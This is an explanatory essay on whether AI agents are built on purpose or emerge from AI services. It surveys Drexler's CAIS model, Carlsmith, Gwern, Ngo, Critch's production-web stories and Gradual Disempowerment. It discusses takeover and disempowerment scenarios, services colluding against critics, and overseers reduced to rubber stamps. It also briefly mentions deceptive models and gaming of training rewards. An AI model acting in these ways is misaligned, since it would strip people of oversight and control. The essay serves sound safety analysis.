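# Are AI agents built on purpose, or do they emerge by accident from AI services?

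## AI services, agents and how one can become the other

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. An AI service performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a text or drafting a plan, and then stops. Companies build both from the same language models, the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT, and the difference can be a short piece of software or a single setting. AI safety researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether agents appear only where somebody sets out to build them.

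### Services

A shopkeeper who sells ceramics online wants German customers. She pastes the description of a vase into a translation program and gets German text back. The job has a clear beginning and end. The program does not touch the shop's website, and whether the vase sells does not affect what the program does next.

Translation is a common example in this debate because it is harder than it looks. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointed out that a translator gets better with a deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering, and that a system could have all of this knowledge at a superhuman level and still apply it only to translation. Such a system would know a lot about the world without having plans for it. It is a service because its work is limited. Shah (2019), in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as a system that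 delivers bounded results for a task, with bounded resources and in bounded time.

Services can also plan. If the shopkeeper asks for a plan to enter the German market and receives six pages of advice, the system has still performed a bounded task, because she decides what to do with the advice.

### Agents

Suppose she types "get the shop ready for German customers" into a different program, which lists the pages of the website, translates them, publishes the new versions and loads each page to check it. It finds that the checkout form rejects German postcodes and rewrites the form, although she never mentioned postcodes. She gave the program a goal, and it worked out the steps as it went.

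There is no agreed definition of an agent, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledges. It defines an agent broadly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This definition is convenient for counting agents, but it includes a chatbot that looks up one fact on the web. *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from the same company, defines agents more narrowly by distinguishing them from workflows. In a *workflow*, programmers fix the order of the steps in advance, for instance "write the advertisement, then translate it", whereas in an agent the language model directs the process and picks the tools itself.

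The narrower distinction is more useful here, though it does not separate services from agents. Drexler treats agents as one class of products that provide services. A program that repairs a single fault in a website, within a fixed budget, and then stops would satisfy Shah's definition of a service even if it chose every step itself. A system becomes more of an agent as it chooses more of the steps and as the bounds on its task loosen.

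### The parts of agency

To pursue anything effectively, a system needs a goal, an understanding of the situation, the ability to plan and a means of carrying out the plan. These are hard to tell apart within one person, but people often divide them among themselves. Someone who consults a career coach gets only the planning from outside. A patient following a treatment at home relies on a doctor for both the diagnosis and the plan, but supplies the goal of getting well and takes the pills. An employer who commissions a website supplies the goal and most of the reasons behind it, and the designer plans and does the work. The executor of a will does nearly everything, but the person who wrote the will supplied the goal.

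Software can be split up in the same ways, and some finer ones. A route planner such as Google Maps plans journeys to destinations that its users choose. In a typical AI agent, a person types the goal, files and search results provide information about the situation, a language model does the planning, and ordinary programs carry out the actions. Engineers call the tools, and the code that connects them to the model, *scaffolding*.

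A system of this kind can pursue a goal even if none of its components does, much as a company can pursue profit without that being the payroll department's goal. This is system-level agency, and someone who inspects the components one at a time can miss it.

It is unsettled how cleanly the parts can be separated. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, which suggests that a planner needs no goal of its own. But developers might find it hard to build a strong, general planner without also producing some goal-directed tendency, and its plans could then serve that tendency as well as the user. The parts also depend on one another. Which facts belong in the picture depends on the goal, and a good plan often includes gathering more information.

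### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler, writing at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described a model of advanced AI called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence belongs to a whole pool of services. The pool can take on any task because it includes the service of developing new services. Drexler offered CAIS as an alternative to an older picture of advanced AI. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers, especially Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), explored the danger of a single AI agent that keeps rewriting itself and pursues its own goals. In CAIS, AI can improve just as fast, but it does so through research and development, which is divided into separate jobs such as designing chips and testing training methods, so no single system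 has to do all of them. The pool can then produce agents if people want them.

### From a language model to a loop

The systems that companies now sell as agents are language models with software around them. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which developers adjust by running enormous quantities of text through the model and correcting its errors. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email, so its effects on the world are at first close to those of the translation program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, classifies GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

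*Tool calls* turn a model's text into actions. The software gives the model a written description of the available tools and how to request them. When the model's output contains such a request, say to run a command or search the web, the software carries it out.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, the coding agent of OpenAI:

1. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, a description of the computer it is running on and the user's message.
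2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call.
3. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back.
4. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user in place of another tool call.

A user who asks for a diagram to be added to a document might see only the final message, after the model has requested a command to print the document and others to change it. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the model the entire conversation history each time, because it does not rely on the model's server to store anything between requests. When the history grows too long for the model, the software replaces it with a condensed version and continues. A fairly simple program loop is therefore largely what keeps a task going from step to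 step. Anthropic's guide similarly describes agents in general as able to handle sophisticated tasks, but typically just models using tools in a loop.

An *approval step* is a point in the loop where the system shows the user what it is about to do, such as delete a file, and waits for the user to agree. *Auto-approval* is a setting that lets the system act without waiting. Programmers can also add other limits, such as a maximum number of cycles.

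Large tasks often involve several copies of a model. An *orchestrator* is the model or program that divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. A *subagent* is a model instance that another model starts and directs for one part. The shop program might give the product pages to one subagent and the legal notices to another. The arrangement is still a workflow if a programmer fixed that division beforehand. When the orchestrator is a model, the division depends on how it interprets the task.

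*Reinforcement learning* is a form of training that usually comes after the model has learned from text. Developers reward the model's good outputs, penalise its bad ones, and adjust its weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. In *agentic* reinforcement learning, the model takes many steps with tools and its reward depends on the final result, whereas a translation model trained on single sentences is rewarded for each sentence.

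### Where agency enters

Agency can enter a system through the model, through the software around it and through the way people use it.

Training affects how long a model keeps working on a task, how well it recovers from a failed step, and how often it calls another tool instead of asking the user a question. A developer who rewards finished tasks can make a model more independent in all three ways. Training can also make a model less independent. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask the user clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

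The software around a model matters even if nobody changes the model. A loop turns one answer into a series of actions, a memory carries work over from one conversation to the next, and connections to an email account or a shop's website determine what the system can act on. Shah made an early version of this point in reply to Drexler, who had stressed that learning normally happens during development and can stop before anyone uses the system. Shah argued that this did not address the real worry, because a trained system with access to an external memory might plan in a way that was separate from its training.

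How a system is used is the easiest of the three to overlook. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, part of a research catalogue of agent products, rates the autonomy of Anthropic's coding tool as a range from level 1 to level 4. The user can move the same product along that range by changing a setting. In "plan mode" the tool is close to a simple chatbot, while with auto-approval on, it plans and takes a series of actions with different tools without asking permission.

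Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together shape how autonomous a deployment is, so autonomy can't be judged from the model alone. Its measurements of Claude Code fit this conclusion. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for the length of a turn, a stretch of uninterrupted work, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests to Anthropic that greater capability was not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool more and given it more ambitious work, and the product itself improved. This evidence covers only one product and about one turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

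### The dispute

Drexler argues that building agents is a design choice that rules and good practice can prevent. Critics reply that agents emerge anyway as people remove approval steps, connect systems and train models to pursue goals.

The disagreement is partly one of degree. Drexler's report lists the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" as a subject for further study, and Shah's summary names a system of services that starts to behave like an agent as one way CAIS could go wrong. The two sides disagree about how often this happens and whether anybody is in a position to stop it. An agent can come about through *deliberate construction*, in which someone knowingly decides to build one, or through *accidental emergence*, in which a system becomes an agent through decisions that people each made for some other reason.

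The difference matters a lot for policy because a rule against building agents works only if someone decides to build one. The shopkeeper's second program could have started as the first and become an agent without anyone making that decision. The company that trained the model might have rewarded it for completing long tasks, since customers pay for completed tasks. The firm that sells the translation program might have added a loop, so that users didn't have to paste in their pages one at a time, and later a connection to the website. The shopkeeper might have grown tired of clicking "allow" and switched the approvals off.

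A rule could instead depend on *measured autonomy*, meaning how far a system acts without people, judged from its design and behaviour rather than its builder's stated aim. Such a rule would cover the shopkeeper's program whatever anyone had intended. But whoever measures autonomy must be able to see the whole system, and the company that supplies the model often cannot. Anthropic reports that when other firms' software calls its models, it cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same task, and it may not see a human review that happens later.

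## The view that agents are a design choice

Drexler's 2019 argument is about what he calls AGI agents, which are more extreme systems than the coding assistants that companies now sell as agents. AGI stands for *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that can handle more or less any intellectual task. An AGI agent is a single system that contains all the abilities it needs, modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. Drexler's claim that agents are optional is about these systems, so a coding assistant with a limited job is not a counterexample.

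### Services can cover the useful tasks

When Drexler wrote, people gave two reasons for expecting AGI agents. Self-improving AI might produce them almost unavoidably, or they might be so valuable that nobody could resist building them.

In response to the point about self-improvement, he argues that if advances in AI can speed up any human task, they can speed up the tasks of AI researchers too. Since that work is already divided into separate jobs, AI can help improve AI without an agent running the process. He also argues that a system able to turn itself into an AGI agent would first have to be good at building AI systems, and its developers could already use that skill to build services.

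People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, and when people want a new ability, the pool of services can develop it. Drexler grants that scientific curiosity and old ambitions will draw some people towards AGI agents, but he thinks economic and military competition do not in themselves require them.

Drexler applies this to a standard example from AI safety, in which somebody tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer and it steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. He replies that medical research consists of many tasks, including modelling cells, running experiments, allocating funding, reviewing proposals and treating patients, and that laws and institutional rules already require people to oversee several of these. Separate systems could do the technical work, at a superhuman level if necessary, without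 any of them having "cure cancer" as its goal.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler intends the "comprehensive" in CAIS to mean the same as the "general" in AGI, so nobody can name a task that an AGI agent could perform and a complete pool of services could not. That leaves open whether a set of services would be as cheap and quick to put together as one agent. The argument also covers only bounded goals. Drexler finds it hard to think of a bounded human goal that something other than services would serve better, and he treats goals that amount to optimising the world separately. Someone who wants to make as much money as possible with as little supervision as possible has an unbounded goal, and dividing the job into supervised services would add supervision that the person wants to avoid.

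### Optimisation as a constraint

Writers on superintelligence have often treated "optimisation power", the capacity to find ever better ways of reaching a goal, as a source of danger. Drexler argues that for bounded tasks it reduces the danger. Engineers who optimise a car for racing end up with one that cannot carry a load of passengers. Similarly, developers who make a translation program as good and as cheap as possible will remove whatever does not help it translate, because idle abilities use computing power. Drexler argues that optimised components of a system for developing AI would likewise have no spare capacity for scheming about world domination.

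Stronger optimisation can make a system take more resources if its task never ends or its score ignores resource use and side effects. To avoid this, developers need to limit the task in space, time and scope, and score the system on the quality of its results minus a penalty for resource use and side effects. Any activity that adds to the penalty without improving the results then lowers the score.

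Drexler uses the same reasoning to answer the best-known argument that capable agents will be dangerous almost whatever their goals. Bostrom argues that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources (the *instrumental convergence* thesis). Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a system whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess turns every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. He accepts the thesis for goals that extend indefinitely into the future. But a program whose goal ends with the translation of one sentence gains nothing by staying in operation afterward, however intelligent it is. Bostrom himself holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on which final goals it could have (the *orthogonality thesis*), and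 those possible goals include ones with an end point.

Language models have weakened part of this case. In 2019 Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Companies now sell single models that translate, plan journeys and write software. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems, and that one general technology had turned out to provide many services. He pointed out that developers still fit a general model to a particular job through extra training and instructions. But instructions do not remove the abilities that the job doesn't need, so a shop's translation program built on such a model would already have most of the abilities it needs to run the website.

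### Many rational parts

Even if every service in the pool were a perfectly rational agent, Drexler considers the case that the pool would behave like one large agent "extraordinarily weak". Many people in AI safety assumed that it would, and he starts from a theorem that seems to support their assumption.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns choices between uncertain outcomes. It applies to an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions of consistency, for example that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. For any such agent there is a *utility function* u that gives each outcome o a number, and the agent always picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

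EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

A system can meet these conditions without doing anything that people would recognise as pursuing a goal. Examples include a system that never acts, one that values all outcomes equally, and one that acts only once, since it makes no second choice that could be inconsistent with the first.

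The theorem also doesn't turn several agents into one. Each has its own utility function, and there is no standard rule for adding them together. Rational agents can even reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A single agent that cared about both players' results would never choose that outcome. Drexler considers this disunity useful because a client can ask one service for a plan and a rival service to find its faults, which would make no sense if the two were really one agent.

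The services might still collude. Drexler lists conditions that make this difficult, including many participants, different histories and objectives, decisions that other participants cannot observe, and several critics, any of which could expose a deception. Developers have reason to want most of these conditions anyway, because varied proposals and independent criticism produce better answers.

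All this shows that a pool of services need not be an agent, but a particular arrangement of services might still be one. Services with different aims can pursue a goal together, as the departments of a company do. Whether they will depends on how people connect them and how alike they are. An orchestrator whose subagents are all copies of the same model lacks some of the variety that the argument about collusion relies on.

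### Which decisions people hand over

Competition might push people to give AI systems control even if they would prefer to keep it. Drexler accepts this for "tactical" decisions, where speed counts. Computers react faster than people when they launch defensive missiles or trade shares at high frequency, and anyone who declines to use them may lose. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually leave more time. Planners have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming response at very short notice, so people can deliberate slowly about a plan and still act on it quickly. And an AI system that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options to a leader, who could choose among them by instinct if time were short.

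An adviser can steer the person who receives its advice, but Drexler argues that developers can avoid rewarding it for persuasion. Let v(a) be the expected value of the result if the client follows advice a, and p(a) the probability that the client follows it. A developer who rewards the adviser for results is roughly rewarding p(a) × v(a), so the adviser can raise its score by being more persuasive. Rewarding v(a) alone removes this incentive, because v(a) assumes that the client follows the advice and so does not depend on p(a). Drexler adds that competition may still favour persuasive advisers if developers measure success by demand, much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

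Drexler's expectation that people will keep their strategic decisions is a forecast about human behaviour. He is thinking of senior decision-makers, who he expects will hold on to their authority unless someone forcibly removes them. A shopkeeper who has clicked "allow" forty times in an afternoon is in a different position. Each click is a small tactical decision, and by Drexler's own argument she has good reason to hand it over. But enough small decisions about prices, suppliers and customers can settle the shop's strategy without her ever choosing one. Data on how users treat approval steps can test the forecast directly.

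### Description and prescription

Drexler offers the services model both as a description of how companies develop AI and as advice to continue that way. The description fitted the products of 2019, which translated languages, recognised faces and steered cars. AI developers also used services themselves, for instance to search for better neural network designs. Drexler considers this match between advice and practice fortunate, because developers more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits what they already do. The interim safety guidelines he suggests are mostly existing good practice.

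The advice is easy to follow only as long as the description holds. If companies begin to build open-ended agents, the advice matters more but becomes harder to follow, because it goes against the direction of the industry. Giving the advice also assumes that developers could do otherwise, and therefore that the description might fail. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by an admirer, presents Drexler's more recent writing as an attempt to show readers the range of systems that people could build before they choose among them, which is not quite prediction or advice.

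### What Drexler concedes

Drexler says plainly that a pool of services that can build anything can build AGI agents. Comprehensive services would lower the barriers to building such agents and, unless constrained, would include building them on request. He writes that these agents could threaten the existence of humanity if people do not properly direct or constrain them. He also expects that, because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI, it will probably come about "unless actively prevented".

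These concessions are compatible with the view that agents are a design choice, because they concern agents that people build deliberately. Drexler offers the reassurance that, if services come first, AGI agents will appear in a world that already has very capable systems for advice and security. People could use these systems to simulate attacks, build defences with a wide margin and monitor dangerous physical equipment. The reassurance depends on people making those preparations in time, and Drexler acknowledges that his sketch of them raises more questions than it can explore.

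Other passages, on accidental emergence, fit the view less well. Drexler treats the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour in AI as a real concern, because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems. He expects some sets of services to routinely interact in harmful ways that nobody intended. He sees this potential in coupled services generally, and names tightly coupled research tools as one place where unsafe agent behaviour might arise. He also denies that there is a "bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, or between agents and non-agents.

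The most damaging of these concessions is that no clear line separates services from agents, because a developer can decide against building an agent only if she can tell that she is about to build one. If services become agents by degrees, she may build one through additions that each look like an improvement to a service. Drexler expects developers to learn from experience, since small failures usually come before large ones and testing will show which arrangements cause problems. He thinks they will study odd behaviour, avoid it or tolerate it, but not ignore it. However, if the odd behaviour is useful, tolerating it could be enough for an agent to emerge.

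### The price of safety

Elsewhere Drexler attributes the danger to bad choices. In his discussion of AI systems for engineering design, he describes a set of components that talk with the client, turn the client's wishes into a technical specification, generate candidate designs, test them in simulation and store the results for later use. No component has the task of improving itself or the state of the world. The classic problems of AI agents would then arise either within narrow bounds or through "reckless choices in AI-system development". In his discussion of medical research, he classes unsafe development as a "bad-actor risk", alongside the misuse of AI by people who mean harm.

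The medical passage depends on the condition that safety need not greatly impede development. If precautions add almost no expense or delay, a careful firm loses no customers to a careless rival with an equally good product, and only somebody reckless or malicious would skip them. But if precautions delay a product by six months, an ordinary firm that wishes nobody any harm has a reason to cut them, and is at a competitive disadvantage if it doesn't. Most firms in that position would do the same, so "bad actor" is the wrong description, and a policy aimed at a few wrongdoers would not address the cause. Drexler does not attach the condition to his remark about reckless choices, but it applies there too, because people call a choice reckless when a safer one was available without unreasonable expense or delay.

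Drexler's fullest argument that safety requires little sacrifice concerns basic research. He distinguishes between taking part in the research, setting its objectives and monitoring its results, and argues that only human participation can slow the work. People can set objectives and monitor results from outside, so research can run at machine speed without escaping human guidance. Basic research produces things like algorithms and training methods, which need not interact with the outside world, whereas applications include programs that publish web pages, send emails or move money. Drexler notes that people who ask about risk usually have applications in mind, but he leaves the development of applications outside the scope of this argument.

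For applications, Drexler argues more briefly that human guidance is part of what makes a product good. A design system that ignored its client's wishes would be useless, so developers have a commercial reason to build the guidance in. This is convincing where the client suffers from a mistake. The shopkeeper cares whether her German pages are right, and a developer who consults her will end up with a better product. The argument is less convincing where the harm falls on other people, or where safety means interrupting the user instead of consulting her beforehand. An approval step before every change slows the program down without improving its German. Drexler himself expects better development tools to offset the temptation to accept risks, but only "to some extent". The 2019 argument therefore doesn't settle how much usefulness developers must give up to make applications safe, which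 also leaves open the claim that dangerous agents are a matter of bad actors.

Agents could still emerge by accident even if the safer arrangement of services had only very small drawbacks. A developer who does not know that an arrangement is turning into an agent has no reason to choose the safer one.

### The view since 2019

*Reframing Superintelligence* came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Drexler revisited its argument in 2023 and thought that the general picture still fitted, since people were mostly using language models as services. But he judged that the breadth of language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that one all-purpose agent would be harder to build than a collection of services. He thought that these models have no goals of their own, but that they can readily play the role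 of a system that has goals, and in doing so become one. He expected people to develop general agents even though services had made them less valuable. He wrote that in the world the services model anticipates, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge easily and perhaps unavoidably.

This is a large concession, because if such agents may be unavoidable, humanity as a whole may not have the choice, even though each developer does. Drexler could still hold, and did, that nobody *needs* an open-ended agent to get the benefits of advanced AI. He knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones. He expected the main threat to come from people who were irresponsible, malicious or seeking power.

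In January 2026 he brought together two years of further articles in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but he disputes that high capability brings such goals. He holds that the conditions for these drives depend on design choices and the structure of tasks. He supports this mainly by contrasting AI development with evolution. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every natural intelligence has a drive to survive. Developers select models for how well they perform tasks, and the training objective does not include the model's survival. A model can reason about goals and act on them, but he regards this as a skill it applies to tasks.

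*Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes replacing a single agent with "agency architectures", which copy how institutions run large projects. Several models generate competing plans, and people choose among them with the help of other systems that identify problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed authority and budgets, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Human organisations sent spacecraft to the Moon in much this way, without any one person understanding the whole project. Drexler thinks the familiar problem of an agent resisting correction does not arise, because revision is already part of the plan.

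He also sees current practice moving in this direction. Systems with many components have become dominant, and he reads today's "agentic" workflows as a way of organising task-focused behaviour, not as the autonomous pursuit of goals. That reading fits many products, such as a coding agent that repairs one fault and stops. But *Framework for a Hypercapable World* bases it on how people arrange such systems, and gives no figures for how long the systems run or how often people intervene. The user's instruction can also be the only thing that limits the task. The same workflow will accept "get the shop ready for German customers", which has a plausible end, and "keep the shop profitable", which has none.

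Saying that dangerous drives depend on design is also a weaker claim than saying that somebody chooses them. If the persistent pursuit of unbounded goals depends on design, it depends on all the decisions that shape the design, including those people make to save time or please customers. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* allows that unified agents "may be developed", and it counts deceptive models and the gaming of training rewards among the real risks that remain for engineers and governments to solve. It says much less about why people might want agents. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists this among the important questions that Drexler mostly doesn't address, and says that people may want agents in some circumstances even in a world with plenty of powerful AI systems that are not agents.

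## The view that agents arise without anyone deciding to build one

Some of Drexler's critics expect people to build agents because agents are worth having. Others expect agents to emerge in systems that people built for something else. Only the second argument contradicts the view that building an agent is a choice, because a firm that builds one for profit has still chosen to, though a strong incentive can make it very hard not to.

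Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave three reasons to expect agents. He had in mind systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. First, such systems are useful, so people may want them. Second, they may be the most efficient way to automate a task with existing techniques, even if the task does not need an agent. Third, planning may develop in a sophisticated system whether or not its developers want it.

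Carlsmith uses the word "incentive" for all three, and explains this with an example about making tables. If people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much or more for tables that don't burn. The carpenter's goal is to make a table, and the flammability is a side effect. Whether it is an accident depends on whether the carpenter knew the wood was flammable.

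Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He would be substantially comforted if agents had no special advantage at the tasks people care about.

### Why people want systems that act

The idea that advanced AI could simply give advice is older than Drexler's report. From 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called *tool AI*. A tool AI calculates which action scores highest on some measure and shows the user the result, as Google Maps does with routes. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all software, programmers could keep the calculation separate and leave the action to a person.

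The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools of this kind would lose to agents on both economics and intelligence. The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a share h of a process's total time, speeding up the other steps can make the process at most 1/h times faster. If a person's checks take half the time a trading program needs for each decision, the firm can at most double its trading speed while it keeps the person.

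The person's share of the total time also grows as the software gets faster. Suppose the shopkeeper's program takes 60 minutes to prepare the German pages and she spends 5 minutes approving its changes. Skipping her approval would save about 8% of the time. If the program becomes ten times faster and she still takes 5 minutes, the whole job takes 11 minutes, and skipping her approval would save about 45%.

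Involving people can make results worse as well as slower. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, often not grandmasters, mostly picked from moves the program suggested. Around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, began to decide games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. People who check a better player also lose practice, so they get worse at checking.

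Gwern adds that customers want results and accept advice as a substitute. A driver, for example, wants to be at the destination, not just to have good directions. Regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but Gwern thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. The demand already exists. Organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents, according to *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

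Even so, plenty of successful software has stayed passive. A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody uses it, and no self-acting rival has replaced it. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "agent", which can mean something that acts unprompted, something that acts on another's behalf or something with goals of its own. Firms buy trading programs that act unprompted and on their behalf, but they don't want the programs to have goals of their own, because such a program might break the law or make money for somebody else. Gwern's economic argument therefore shows demand for systems that act, but doesn't show demand for systems with their own goals.

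The argument about intelligence is more ambitious because it implies that agents would be better even at giving advice. A system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a potter wants to find the kiln temperature at which a glaze starts to run, to within a thousandth of the possible range. She would need roughly a thousand firings at random temperatures, but only ten if she always tries the middle of the remaining range, because each firing halves that range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In simple problems like this, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

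Gwern gives the Go program AlphaGo as a real example. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could try positions that weren't in the records.

There is also a short proof that an agent can perform at least as well as a tool. An agent can always give its answer without acting, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it does better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also covers only performance. A buyer who needs to be certain that a system will not act cannot get that certainty from an agent that has merely learned when not to.

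Many of the things Gwern's essay counts as actions are also very small, such as a translation network giving more weight to certain words in a sentence. A network that does this is still a service, because it stops when it reaches the end of the text. In the discussion below his summary, Shah pointed out that some services in Drexler's model exist to improve the thinking of others, so the pool of services gets much of this benefit without a single agent. He still expected agents to outcompete services, because he thought removing the boundaries between services would bring large gains.

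Gwern's argument is entirely about incentives. The "want" in his title refers to what buyers want, and somebody who buys an agent for these reasons knows what they are buying. Carlsmith makes a similar case with more doubt. Creating products, running experiments and pursuing political goals all seem to him to require planning. But claims that AI will need whatever abilities people use for a task have, in his view, a "quite poor" record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little broad understanding of what is going on around them. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that plan, not the unbounded agents that Drexler mostly had in mind, so he and Drexler could both be right if people want many agents but hardly any unbounded ones.

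### The executive who adds nothing

A company that buys only services could also end up with an agent, as *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019) describes. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He disagreed with Drexler about what would happen next.

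In one scenario, a chief executive gets strategic advice from one AI service and has another carry out the strategy. At first she improves on the advice, but eventually she can't improve on either the advice or the implementation, so the company has no reason to keep her. Her employers connect the services directly, creating one system that makes decisions and acts on them. Ngo thought this system might well receive an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value.

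According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this is dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models. Drexler had commented on early drafts of Ngo's summary, but Ngo warned that he might still have misrepresented Drexler in places. If Ngo's account is right, the admission is important because Drexler expected leaders to keep strategic decisions even where they delegate tactical ones, and a chief executive's decisions are among the most strategic a company makes.

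The argument depends on the company finding out that its executive adds nothing. Chess players could find this out because they play thousands of games with clear results. A company has only one history, and when it does badly, people can argue for years about who was at fault. Shareholders also want someone they can dismiss, and courts want someone they can hold responsible.

These are good reasons to keep an executive in her job, but they don't guarantee that she has any influence. Carlsmith notes that if a person's part in a process doesn't meaningfully constrain the system, it may not matter whether a person or a machine performs it. This applies to an executive who signs whatever the advisory service recommends. The company then has an agent, and nobody had to decide to remove her. Gwern saw signs of the same thing in the American drone programme, where a shortage of pilots and operational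 pressure were slowly turning human overseers into rubber stamps.

Ngo's scenario is partly deliberate and partly accidental. Somebody who types "maximise shareholder value" into a system that runs a company has knowingly given it a goal. But people could take all the earlier steps for other reasons, such as saving a salary or getting a contract out by Friday, and may never ask whether they are building an agent.

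### Competition between firms

A company that sees the danger could keep its executive and accept somewhat worse results, but its competitors might not. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) traced the consequences in a set of stories about a "production web".

In one version, technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can let it manage their staff directly. Firms that automate less start to fall behind, so they copy the leaders. The most automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mainly with one another, because they make deals faster than firms run by people. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers with software and robots and given them generous severance pay.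 People receive very cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people realise that the firms are not serving their long-term interests, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

Critch then changes the details. Engineers automate their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of losing the firms' business to digital currencies, and the story ends the same way. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which means it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course.

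The automated firms in Critch's stories are agents by most definitions, and people set them up knowing that the software would make decisions. Nobody planned the web as a whole, but Critch deliberately avoids calling that process an agent, because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it's worth. The stories are therefore weak evidence that agents arise by accident, though they are better evidence that a firm's freedom to do without agents may be of little use to it.

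One objection is that the owners of these firms would not want this outcome. If every automated executive did what its owners wanted, it could explain the danger to the board and ask for new instructions. Critch replied, in the discussion that followed, that the board would already have given up such conversations. At first the automated executive meets the board regularly to check that it approves of the executive's decisions. The board finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that they all stop, but they never agree to.

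In this answer, the problem is a failure to bargain, much like the prisoner's dilemma. One board cannot change the outcome by holding out, but a rule that binds all the boards could, because no board would then lose business by keeping its meetings. Critch expects such rules to come under the same competitive pressure. In one of his stories, countries with looser regulation attract the automated firms and grow richer, until stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

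Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, firms and governments lose much of their practical reason to keep people well off, and people lose the influence that came with being needed. This can happen without a sudden leap in AI or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

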